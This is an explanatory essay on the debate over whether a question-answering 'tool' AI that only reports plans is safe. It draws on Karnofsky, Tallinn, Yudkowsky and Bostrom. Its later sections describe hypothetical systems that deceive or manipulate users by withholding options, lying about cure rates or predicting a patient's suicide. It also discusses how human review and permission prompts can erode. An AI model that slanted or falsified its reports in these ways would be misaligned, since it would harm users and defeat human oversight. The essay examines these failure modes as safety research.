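# Whether a question-answering AI can be made safe by specifying exactly what it may do

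## Tools, oracles and the scope of a question-answering system

A tool AI is an AI system that computes an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who then decides what to do with it. It is usually contrasted with an agent, which chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out itself. Route planners such as Google Maps are familiar tools. They work out a route and display it, and a person does the driving. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed building far more capable systems on the same pattern, up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or beats people in every intellectual field. His critics accepted route planners but objected to "answer any question", which is easy to say but which somebody eventually has to turn into a program.

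Most of the dispute took place on the discussion site LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote about question-answering machines in *Dreams of friendliness* on 30 August 2008. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, later discussed a general system modelled on Google Maps in a telephone call on 10 May 2011 and in emails from 12 May to 24 June (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky published his essay, a review of the Institute as a place to donate, on 11 May 2012. Yudkowsky replied within three months, discussing what the tool proposal involves when written as mathematics. A commenter on his reply suggested building a general system out of many narrow tools.

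### Reporting and acting

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D, and this shared step contains all the intelligence. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky thinks programmers can separate the two steps in most or all modern software, which would let them choose whether a program summarizes or executes. One of his examples is Watson, IBM's quiz program, which played *Jeopardy!* as an agent but could instead have listed its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

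The distinction between tools and agents concerns what happens to a result after the machine has computed it, and is separate from the range of questions the machine can answer. Many agents are narrow. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong page about this part of the essay, mentioned scripts that check servers and send mail, and the robot that cleaned his living room. Tools can also be narrow or general, and two more terms distinguish narrow from general.

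A narrow planner is a program that searches for the best plan within a small model of the world, such as a road map, that its programmers fixed in advance. An oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions, which can come from any field unless the term is qualified. (In the theory of computation, "oracle" has an older, unrelated meaning, an imaginary device that solves any problem of a given class in a single step.) A narrow planner and an oracle may both be tools, since both may do nothing except report.

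Karnofsky's use of "tool" and "oracle" shifted. In a phone call in May 2011 he described a computer that would report the results of possible actions without acting on them, and said that some people call this "Oracle AI". On 26 May he told Tallinn that he thought of his system as a form of oracle. A year later he insisted that the two differ in an important way. He wrote that the discussions of oracles he had seen presented either a hostile AI trapped in a box or an AI carefully designed to "wish" to answer helpfully, whereas a tool has no wishes. His definition of "tool" therefore covers both how the machine works inside and how people use it. The simpler definition, a system that shows its result to a person who decides, makes no claim about the inner workings. It seems the better starting point, because much of the later argument was about those workings.

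### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In an email of 25 May 2011, Tallinn told Karnofsky about a different classification, from a forthcoming book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It distinguished oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a high-level command and then wait for the next one; and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. The book, published as *Superintelligence* (2014), added tools, meaning systems that do not pursue goals.

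Suppose someone has to get to the office. An oracle gives her directions if she asks for them. A genie drives her there if she tells it to, parks, and does nothing more until her next instruction. A sovereign might run her whole working life and decide for itself whether she should go to the office that day.

*Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary that a LessWrong reading group used in December 2014, shows that the boundaries between tools, oracles and other classes of AI are unclear. Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle that far outperforms people at arithmetic. For him, an oracle may be a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering. The summary's notes try to arrange the classes by how far a system pursues goals and how much say people keep in what it does, but acknowledge that tools end up in two places. One can imagine a machine that reads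 scientific papers and writes good popular books, with no goal and nobody directing it. It would hardly qualify as a tool under the definition of a tool as something that reports to a person who decides. Arbital's *Oracle*, an encyclopedia-style entry, classifies oracles as a type of genie, presumably because answering a question is one of the orders a machine can carry out.

Bostrom puts limited weight on the distinctions between these systems. He holds that any of them could more or less emulate the others, so they differ less in what they can ultimately do than in how people try to control them. An oracle, for example, can be made to act by adding a master loop, a short program that repeatedly asks the oracle what to do next and carries out the answer. Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would turn Karnofsky's system into a genie or a sovereign, and whether this was rather trivial.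 Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". Bostrom also suggests that a genie could have a preview function, which describes what the genie is about to do before it does it. If people only ever ran the preview, the genie would for practical purposes be an oracle.

An engineer therefore needs to know a system's scope to work out what to build and what to worry about, since knowing only that it is "an oracle" helps rather little.

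### The four parts of a scope

The scope of a question-answering system consists of four things together:

- the questions it accepts;
- the form of answer it may give;
- the data and actions available to it while it works;
- the criterion by which it prefers one answer to another.

A specification states the scope exactly enough for someone to program or train a system to stay within it. "Answer the user's questions helpfully" describes a scope in English but leaves almost all of it unspecified.

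Designers can restrict one part of the system without restricting the others. *From Superinelligence* [sic], a set of unsigned notes on Bostrom's chapter, lists oracles that take questions only from one domain, such as mathematics, and oracles that may answer only yes or no, or only with a probability. An oracle whose answers are limited in this way might still accept questions about anything. Karnofsky's instructions for a tool cover the other two parts, the data set D and the criterion, which is his parameter P. D is fixed, though he would allow a few simple actions that the programmers have chosen beforehand and judged safe, such as querying a Google service for more data.

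The criterion for a good answer is the easiest of the four to forget, since people don't have to define one in conversation. But a machine needs one because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Dreams of Friendliness*, it must select its reply from all possible replies. The criterion could be expected accuracy, for example, or the user's satisfaction. These often favor the same answer, but a patient with a bad prognosis may be much more satisfied with a false report than with a true one.

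### A route planner

A map shows four places, A, B, C and D. The road from A to C takes 4 minutes and the road from C to B takes 5. The road from A to D takes 3 minutes and the road from D to B takes 8. A driver at A asks for the quickest way to B.

The planner can find the quickest route from A to B by always extending the quickest partial route it has. From A it can reach D in 3 minutes and C in 4. It extends the route through D first and reaches B in 3 + 8 = 11 minutes. It cannot stop there, because the partial route to C has taken only 4 minutes and could still lead to B in less than 11. Extending that route gives 4 + 5 = 9. No other partial route remains, so the planner returns A–C–B, at 9 minutes. A program that only chose the quickest road out of A would have gone through D and taken two minutes longer.

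The programmers listed the planner's whole scope before it ran. It accepts pairs of places on the map, and its answer must be an unbroken chain of roads from the first place to the second. It can only add up its four numbers, compare the totals to find the smallest, and display the result. In Karnofsky's notation, D is the map, P is the time saved, and A (the action, not the place) is the drive through C.

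The model contains places, roads and minutes, but nothing that represents the driver or what she thinks of the answer. If she dislikes the junction at C and goes through D whatever the screen shows, the totals are still 9 and 11. Neither her belief nor her obedience affects any number the planner compares, so it cannot rank a route higher because she would believe in it more readily, or word the directions to persuade her. If she crosses out the road from C to B and asks again, the program does a new sum on a different map and gives her the route through D at 11 minutes. Karnofsky considers it important that the user can ask again in this way. A user of Google Maps who dislikes a route, for whatever reason, can change some settings and look at another.

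None of this guarantees a correct answer. If the road from C to B closed this morning and the map is a day old, the planner will still recommend that road, and the driver will sit in a queue. But the kind of error is predictable, because the planner outputs only a list of roads between A and B, whatever goes wrong with the data, and the driver can see for herself that the road is closed.

### An open question

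The same driver, still at A and due at a meeting at B at nine o'clock, might ask a general system, "How do I make sure I don't miss the meeting?"

The user's sentence doesn't include a starting point or destination. The system has to work out which meeting she means and whether arriving ten minutes late would count as missing it. It would also have had to accept any other sentence she typed, so nobody can list the permitted questions in advance as pairs of places on a map.

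The answer could be a route, a time to leave, a taxi firm's number or a link for joining by video. It could also be a draft email asking the chair to move the meeting to the afternoon, a sensible answer that many human assistants would think of before they considered the route.

To come up with it, the system needs different data, about the chair's diary, the other people attending and how firm the nine o'clock start is. Her question does not settle whether the system may read her mailbox to find this out, or whether she wants it to send the email or only draft it. The system is acting as an agent if it decides to send the email itself, but it is still a tool if it shows her the draft and leaves the decision to her.

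Her question also doesn't include a criterion for ranking the answers. Suppose the road through C would get her there on time 90% of the time, and the chair would agree to an emailed request to move the meeting 95% of the time. If the system ranks answers by her chance of not missing the meeting, the email wins. If it ranks them by how little trouble they cause other people, the road wins. If it ranks them by how pleased she is when she reads the reply, assuring her that she has plenty of time might beat both. All three criteria are fair readings of what she typed.

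So all four parts of the scope are missing, and when the system fills them in, it also has to reason about people. The email is worth 0.95 only if she sends it. A system that scores its answers by their results has to estimate whether she will, which depends partly on how it words the suggestion. Unlike the route planner's model, which left out the driver, this model has to predict what the person receiving the answer will do.

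A designer can restore the limits by accepting only requests for directions, but the system is then a narrow planner again. If the system is to remain general, someone or something else must supply the scope for each question. In the emails, Karnofsky gives the central part of this job to a component that would understand what the speaker wants about as well as a person does. Tallinn suspected that the comparison with Google Maps obscured the difficulty. On 26 May 2011 he told Karnofsky that the proposed system was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well below human level in some crucial respect, or an oracle in disguise, which seemed safe because the two of them were picturing it at work in a narrow domain. Based on Karnofsky's replies up to then, Tallinn leaned toward the narrow reading. Karnofsky rejected that reading on 15 June, saying he did not think of the system as necessarily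 narrow.

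## The case for a general tool that only reports

On 18 May 2011, four weeks before he told Tallinn that his system need not be narrow, Karnofsky had written it out as a short program. He called it the "Google Maps AGI". With simpler names for its parts, it looks like this:

```
score = build_score(request)
for each action on the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) beats the best so far:
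        best = action
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the user would prefer. The loop then goes through a fixed list of actions. For each action, it uses a fixed set of data to predict what would happen if somebody took it, scores that outcome, and keeps the action if its score is the highest so far. The last line displays the action with the highest score. Karnofsky imagined a display like Google Maps that would break the plan into parts and show the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions.

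To turn the tool into an agent, a programmer would need to change only the last line, replacing it with an instruction to carry out the highest-scoring action. Karnofsky suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If he was right, a programmer can always make the machine stop after the scoring and report the results.

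He used this to challenge the Singularity Institute, which hoped to make an agent safe by giving it a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in harmony with what people want. He argued that programmers who understand an AGI well enough to write its utility function by hand should also be able to replace an instruction to act with an instruction to report. The swap might be impossible in some AGIs, such as an enhanced copy of a human mind whose workings its makers cannot see, but nobody could install a Friendly utility function in one of those either.

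A tool that only reports lets people examine a plan before anything happens. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute launched an agent it believed to be Friendly, even after a hundred highly qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. *Tools versus agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. If the lethal plan scores higher, an agent carries it out, whereas a tool only displays it, so the user can see that she worded her request badly and change it. Karnofsky suggested that researchers could test any utility function this way before giving it to an agent.

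### The one part that had to be new

Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers. People already understand requests, and computers already run through lists, compare numbers and draw maps. He expected scientists to work out how humans get from data to predictions, and then to run the same method on better hardware with more data, so even prediction would not need a new kind of thinking. He compared this to arithmetic, where machines overtook people practically overnight once people knew how to make a machine calculate, without the machines rewriting their own code.

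The prediction function worried Tallinn. On the phone he had said that a machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to work out or check an answer. He later proposed a test for anyone with a seemingly safe oracle, who would ask it something really hard, such as whether a given program will ever stop running, and explain what guarantees that its efforts to answer have no harmful side effects. By June he was calling the function a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. The two men had agreed by then to treat the system as a full AGI, and most of its intelligence had to be in that function.

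Karnofsky answered that anything able to choose between courses of action must be able to estimate the results of an action without taking it, as people do. The function that makes these estimates would apply a formula to digital representations of an action and some data. Computers routinely apply complex formulas to complex data, and he could not see how this function would interfere with the world.

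That is a good answer if the function really is a formula that runs on the hardware it has and then stops. Karnofsky assumed that superhuman prediction could take this form, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had a working example to settle the question. Yudkowsky later complained that the program had four components that were named but not explained, including prediction.

### Why he expected honest reports

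Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason to expect it to mislead anyone on purpose, since its loop scores actions and never scores the report.

The driver wants to be sure she doesn't miss her nine o'clock meeting. Driving through C scores 0.90 and emailing the chair to ask for a later start scores 0.95, so the program reports the email. But suppose she hates asking for favors. There is only an even chance that she will send the email, and if she doesn't, she will hesitate too long and miss the meeting. Advice to send it then scores 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, while advice to drive, which she would certainly follow, scores 0.90. A program that scored its advice by results could therefore score higher by hiding the email from her or exaggerating how gladly the chair would agree.

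Karnofsky's program never calculates the 0.475 figure. It scores each action as if the user had already taken it, and it finishes scoring before it reports. It never compares different ways of telling her the results.

All this depends on what `predict` predicts. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that it could mean what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program outputs it. Under the second meaning, the 0.475 returns, along with the reason to slant the advice. Karnofsky's description fits the first meaning, but a designer would have to make sure `predict` works that way.

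For Karnofsky, his tool differed from the boxed AI and the AI that wishes to help because it had no such reason. Keepers have to control the boxed AI by force, and the helpful AI needs a utility function that he thought was probably as hard to write as a Friendly one. A tool needs neither force nor such a utility function. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something.

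He also wrote in 2012 that a tool has no driving utility function, although his 2011 program has a utility function in its first line. The two are compatible if the function only ranks the list. The program makes a new function for each request, and it doesn't choose what to display, or do anything else, to raise the score. Tallinn doubted that anyone could separate this class of machine so neatly from others. He thought that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and that nearly every AI system contained parts that explicitly maximize something.

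### Self-improvement, data and the race for power

Karnofsky often encountered three arguments that a general AI would not stay a tool. One was that many people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own source code, and expected such a program to become an agent. He doubted both claims. A program can learn chess by trial and error because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but he thought it would need a perfect simulation of the real world to learn general intelligence that way. Without one, its programmers would have to define intelligence well enough to tell good changes to the code from bad ones. People who understood intelligence that well could probably build the tool directly. If they did use self-improvement, they could stop it after a set number of rounds and have a more powerful tool.

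Tallinn thought the first AGI would find many easy ways to improve itself. He reasoned that human intelligence is a recent product of evolution, which selected for the survival of genes and had to build brains out of unsuitable materials. He added that software teams always need skilled programmers and would be tempted to have a new AGI work on its own code. Karnofsky granted a substantial probability that an AGI could improve its own prediction method, but he expected developers to ask it for suggestions and consider them, as a driver considers a suggested route. The remaining disagreement was about whether developers would keep checking the suggestions.

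The objection about data collection was that a machine may need more information to score its options, and getting information is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool, whose data set is fixed, would only report what more it would collect and why. In the driver's case, it would suggest finding out whether the chair is free at ten, but would not open the chair's diary itself. Programmers could later let it skip particular steps of human review, one field at a time, once they saw that those steps worked as intended. This answers the objection to the program as he wrote it, but each review step the programmers drop moves the system a little closer to being an agent.

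People also told Karnofsky that teams racing for power would choose agents. He argued that this did not help the Institute's case, because a programmer greedy enough to launch an untested AGI would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. The remedy, he said, was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a strong criticism of the Institute, but it gives nobody in the race a reason to prefer a tool. People who are not greedy for power also face pressure to build agents. Another reader of Objection 2 listed automatic cars, high-frequency trading and airplane autopilots, where people hand over decisions because computers are faster or better at them.

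On 13 May 2011 Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that a general tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve any user's aims, good or bad. Two days later, when he compared it with Google Maps, he imagined a user typing in the goal of becoming powerful. He thought the first reckless and unethical person to switch one on would probably win control of the world by asking it for superweapons and keeping it firmly in tool mode. He worried about this more than about somebody attaching a master loop.

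He thought the tool would be safe if its user had good intentions, particularly if the user was willing to let other people impose checks and balances. So he was claiming that the machine would not pursue aims of its own, and he left misuse to other safeguards. Tallinn thought good intentions were not enough, since a bug or an ambiguous question could also lead to disaster.

### The forecast

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that the tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work". His main evidence was that practically all existing software could run as a tool. He had told Tallinn that people don't connect such software to anything that acts until they are very confident it is safe.

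Tallinn tried to quantify the disagreement. He took Karnofsky to be at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for the moment. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for the combined probability to reach 99%. Tallinn put the combined probability below 10% just because there were so many conditions, and probably below 1% once he considered the other evidence. Even 10% is a severe estimate, since three independent conditions at 90% each would give 73%, and each would have to fall to about 46% to give 10%.

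The essayist Gwern predicted the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expected AIs that only compute and advise to be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that act for themselves.

Karnofsky himself had moved some way toward this view by 2016. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled having thought that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons for the change. He had not seen any AI researchers use the distinction to answer Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, and now thought it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and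 deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

The first general systems to reach the public were nevertheless close to what he had described. Chat systems such as ChatGPT took questions from almost any field, replied in text and left the user to act. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of the two forecasts, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in these systems, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were turning them into agents as fast as they could.

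Agents came into wide use over 2025 and 2026, at first mostly for programming. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), described them as thriving in software development but barely existing anywhere else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that agents differ from chatbots by directing their own work in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating.

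Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve individual actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August new sessions on several of its plans would by default stop asking and let an automated check decide which actions to block. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. One of its reasons was that users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Although most of those prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and users rejected whole plans far more often, users who approve nearly every prompt exercise little control over individual actions.

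Karnofsky's forecast was about AGI, so these products test it only indirectly. They support his claim that programmers can separate reporting from acting, since a Claude Code user can use a keyboard shortcut to switch between approving actions and letting them run without approval. He was less accurate about which setting would become the default. Anthropic says it changed the default only after its tests found the automated check at least as safe as manual review. Karnofsky had said programmers might relax human review of data collection in roughly this way.

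## The case that the dangers appear once the task is written down

Karnofsky had written his tool as a short program, but he described the difficult parts, including the report to the user, only in English. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that "a thingy that shows you plans" sounds simple because it is in the language people use to describe one another. He then described the same system in terms closer to a program, as one that models the user and the world, predicts how closely the user's beliefs will match the world after each explanation it could give, and uses those predictions to choose what to tell the user.

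His objection comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general system must answer questions that nobody listed in advance.
2. It therefore needs a criterion that can rank answers nobody foresaw.
3. The known criteria each rank some harmful answers above good ones.
4. So leaving out the instruction to carry out the plan does not make the system safe.

In his reply, Yudkowsky also defended the Singularity Institute. He took Karnofsky to be implying that the Institute's work on safe agents would be wasted if tools were the better design. He answered that tools and agents would look much more alike inside than outside, since both need a model of the world and some way of finding the user within it. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an expert in selling oranges could not help a banana company. His argument supports the fairly modest claim that the same specialists would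 need to check a tool. He left open whether a tool might be the best design.

### Questions nobody listed

The first premise is almost true by definition, because a system that accepts only listed questions is not general. Karnofsky wanted a system that could cure diseases and invent weapons. Tallinn suspected that Karnofsky overlooked this when he judged the system's safety.

On 25 May 2011 Tallinn asked whether the system would need to contain a complete oracle to count as an AGI. He reasoned that if an oracle could answer some questions that the system couldn't, the system would predict badly wherever those questions mattered. The next day he argued that the system was either narrow and weak at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or an oracle that the two men pictured only in narrow uses.

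The route planner is safe and limited for the same reason. It has no model of people, so it cannot manipulate the driver, but it also cannot work out whether the chair of her meeting would agree to a later start. A model of people good enough to predict the chair's answer would also give the program most of what it needs to persuade people.

Karnofsky accepted neither half of the dilemma. He could easily imagine a machine intelligent enough to cure every disease but unable to improve its own method of prediction. Tallinn took this to mean the machine was narrow after all, since it couldn't program well and couldn't predict individuals in areas where they surpassed it. Karnofsky answered on 15 June that some things may be impossible at any level of intelligence. Evolution developed the human method of prediction by trial and error over millions of years, and a machine might not be able to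 improve on it without a similarly long process. People are much smarter than insects and still can't predict a given insect's behavior very precisely. And if the machine could usefully reprogram itself, its owner could decide not to ask it to.

This does find a gap in the dilemma, because a system can lack an impossible ability without being narrow. But the gap does little to make a system safe, because a machine can influence a person without predicting her precisely, as advertisers do using averages. On 21 June Tallinn conceded the point about definitions, and from then on the two men discussed a real oracle, one better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming.

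The dilemma shows that the good record of route planners is very weak evidence that such an oracle would be safe, since much of the planners' safety comes from what they cannot do. It does not prove that the oracle would be dangerous.

### Four unexplained parts

If a system accepts any question, its possible answers are open-ended, and something has to rank them. Karnofsky's program builds a new scoring rule from each request, which seems to avoid the need for a single criterion that covers every question. But the part that builds the rules must then handle any request, including those its programmers never imagined, so it faces the same difficulty. A system could reply "I don't know" to every unforeseen question, but it would then be a narrow planner again.

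The scoring rule is the first of four components of the program that Yudkowsky called "magical". He meant this as a technical term for a part whose workings nobody has explained. The four are:

- a component that grasps what the user wants;
- a model of the world that predicts what actions lead to;
- a way of finding a good plan without trying every possible one;
- a way of explaining the plan to the user.

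Chat systems now interpret most everyday requests well enough to be useful, so the first component looks less mysterious than it did in 2012. But understanding a request is still easier than ranking every outcome that could satisfy it. In a later comment, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Someone asking for a rescue plan probably wouldn't think to mention the music. If the scoring rule leaves it out too, both plans get the same score, and the program might recommend either.

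Karnofsky could answer that the user will notice the loss in the report and ask again. This works if the report mentions the music. But every action has far too many consequences for her to read them all, so the program has to select the ones she would care about. The first component therefore has to work properly before the fourth can correct its mistakes.

Karnofsky expected scientists to copy the second component, the model of the world, from the human brain. Yudkowsky's objection to that plan came from his discussion of the third component.

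### Finding a plan without trying them all

Karnofsky's loop tries every action on its list, but Google Maps doesn't try every route. Yudkowsky said that if he were designing Google Maps, he would start with A\* ("A-star"), a standard search method. For each partial route, A\* adds the time taken so far to an optimistic estimate of the time remaining, and it always extends the partial route with the lowest total.

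On the small map, the driver can reach C in 4 minutes and D in 3. Suppose the program estimates from straight-line distances that B is 5 minutes from C, which is correct, and 3 minutes from D, when the road actually takes 8. The estimated totals are 4 + 5 = 9 minutes through C and 3 + 3 = 6 through D. A\* extends the route through D first and reaches B in 11 minutes. Since 9 is less than 11, it then extends the route through C and returns that route, which is the correct answer at 9 minutes.

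If A\* is too slow, a programmer can use a weighted version, which multiplies the estimates by some number to finish sooner. Doubling them gives 4 + 10 = 14 through C and 3 + 6 = 9 through D. The program extends the route through D and reaches B in 11 minutes. Because 11 is less than 14, it stops and recommends this route, even though it is the slower one. The method guarantees only that the route takes no more than twice as long as the best one, or 18 minutes here.

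Both versions rank faster routes higher, and both can calculate the exact time of any route they evaluate. They recommend different routes because they search differently. Predicting what a planner will recommend therefore requires understanding its search method as well as its criterion.

A programmer who writes a route planner for a road map at least knows how bad its answer can be. Yudkowsky says Rubik's Cube is harder because nobody has a perfect way to measure how many moves separate two positions, even though anyone can check what a given sequence of moves does. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. In 2012 people still could not compute the shortest solution for every position. He expected a general planner to be much further from the best answer. At best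 it would find a good answer, and which one it found would depend partly on the criterion and partly on which answers its method could easily generate.

Yudkowsky also used the cube to argue against the idea of running a human prediction method on faster hardware. Nobody can find a 20-move solution by ordinary thinking. People got there by studying the puzzle's structure for decades and writing programs that solve it differently from the brain. A planner that improved on their work would have to do original computer science and write its own code. One reader added that a system that does long research and writes programs for its own internal experiments seems much more effective than a chess program with a fixed method, and potentially much riskier. Such a system is hard to regard as the single formula that Karnofsky described to Tallinn.

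This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can predict a general planner's answers from its criterion alone, but not to think the answers will be harmful. If a planner solves the cube in 25 moves, the only harm is a few lost seconds. A planner is dangerous only if its possible plans also include harmful ones that score well.

### Explaining the plan

Karnofsky relied on the user to catch those plans, but Yudkowsky asked what the user would have to examine. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might tell a player to move a pawn or lose the game. If she asked why, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, each ending in a score from a formula for judging positions. Or an oracle might print a DNA sequence and claim that it codes for a protein that cures cancer. Yudkowsky thought people could not even confirm for themselves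 that the protein would fold into the predicted shape.

The protein example is dated, because programs such as AlphaFold now predict the shapes of many proteins well. A scientist could compare the oracle's claim with one of those predictions, or make the protein and test it, just as the chess player could try the pawn move. People often check a recommendation without following the reasoning behind it. But tests only reveal the effects somebody thought to look for, and some plans are too large to try first.

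Google Maps avoids the problem because its designers knew what drivers needed to see and drew the map and the route accordingly. Another commenter pointed out that a general system has no such designer for each kind of answer. It would have to work out for itself how best to present each kind, such as showing a route on a map and a treatment in some other way. To do this, it would need some idea of what makes one explanation more useful than another.

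The user could require the plan to be understandable. The system would then have to compare explanations by what people understand after reading them, and Yudkowsky wrote that other things start to go wrong at this point.

### The cheapest way to be rid of a disease

His example came from Viliam_Bur, a LessWrong commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that she can't get rid of it, that she will die soon whatever she does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that she will believe this and kill herself. Her death would end the disease at no cost, so the answer satisfies the literal terms of the question.

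Yudkowsky considered three criteria for ranking such answers, and each goes wrong in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose a treatment cures 80% of the patients who finish it, but only half of patients like her finish. An honest reply would put her chance of a cure at 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

**Accuracy of what the user believes.** A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a cure as 1 and no cure as 0. A lower average is better. The honest forecast of 40% has an average error of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. The forecast of certain death has almost no error, because she makes it come true. The criterion therefore ranks the deadly reply first, even though the honest reply gives her the best possible estimate of her chances under treatment.

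**Goodness of the outcome.** If a good outcome means that she is alive and well, the deadly reply ranks last. But suppose the system could falsely tell her that the treatment cures everyone who finishes it. If 90% of patients who believed this would finish, and the treatment cures 80% of those who do, her chance of a cure would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so the lie would rank above the truth. Some people would forgive this lie, but it still damages Karnofsky's safeguard, because a user with false information about a plan cannot check it and because the system is using its own definition of "good".

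A system that ranks replies by how happy the user becomes has an incentive to persuade her to take drugs that make her feel wonderful, whether or not they help with her disease.

The obvious repair is to combine the criteria by allowing only true statements and ranking them by the patient's health. This rule would exclude both the lie and the deadly forecast, and it would rank the honest reply above the drugs. It is an improvement, but the system could still gain by leaving things out. If it mentioned the 80% cure rate but not the number of patients who give up, perhaps 60% would finish treatment, and her chance of a cure would rise to 48%. Each repair seems to leave a smaller fault, but three examples are too few to show whether further repairs would eventually remove them all.

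*Tools versus agents* offers a more general reason to think they won't. If a system judges its summaries by how people react, it can score well by writing whatever gets the right reaction. If its designers write an objective standard instead, they may forget to include something, such as human autonomy or the value of the company of equals, and the system will sacrifice it wherever doing so raises the score. The designers also can't just compare sample summaries and choose the best, because they don't know what the summaries leave out of the plans they describe. They could practice on toy problems, but a standard that works on those may fail on a plan that changes the world.

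A forgotten value matters more when the system has more options. The route planner ignores scenery, but the driver loses very little when there are only two roads to choose from. A system that can rearrange hospitals or cities has many more ways to save a minute by sacrificing something nobody mentioned. The argument is therefore strongest for the powerful, general system that Karnofsky had in mind.

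The argument also applies only if the system selects its replies by their predicted effects on the reader. Karnofsky's loop scores actions as if someone had already taken them. One commenter suggested making this assumption explicit by replacing the user, in the system's model, with a similar person who always does as he is told. If the goal were the user's happiness, such a system would still recommend the drugs, but it would gain nothing by tricking her into taking them. She could read the recommendation and refuse. This change removes the incentive to manipulate her but does not prevent the system from recommending a bad plan. Karnofsky had claimed roughly the same for his tool.

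Yudkowsky promised that if somebody showed him a specification, he would ask for its vague parts in mathematical terms and then show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain. A commenter on his reply made a similar demand: "Don't talk about what the Tool AI doesn't do, say what it does." This is fair to ask of a designer, since "it never acts" describes a calculator and an oracle equally well. It is weaker as evidence of danger, because Yudkowsky was predicting flaws in designs that nobody had written yet. Karnofsky replied by proposing a design.

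### A tool version of AIXI

He chose AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward, and it always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. To predict what will happen, it considers every program that could have produced its observations, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but its equations leave much less room for vagueness than English does.

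In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky supposed that somebody had found an efficient approximation. He would use it to compute an optimal policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A fixed procedure, with no goal of its own, would print the policy in readable form, and another would answer questions such as how the policy would affect a given thing. The program would contain no code for carrying out the policy. If the policy looked destructive, the users would adjust the goal and run the program again. Once a policy looked safe, they would carry it out by other means, and after enough good results they might automate more of the process. Karnofsky thought this was better than working out a theory of Friendliness beforehand, because people could learn by experiment.

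Yudkowsky's main objection was to the first step. For example, suppose only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so they get 80% and 20% of the total weight. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left key and 0 for pressing the right, and the longer program predicts the opposite. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left key and 0.2 for the right, so AIXI presses the left.

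This calculation uses only the lengths of the programs and the rewards they predict, not what the programs represent. One could describe a room with a person in it and the other a swarm of particles, and the answer would be the same. The full version sums over an enormous number of programs, and the people using it wouldn't know whether a given one describes the world in terms of atoms, quantum fields or, as Yudkowsky put it, "giant moving paperclips".

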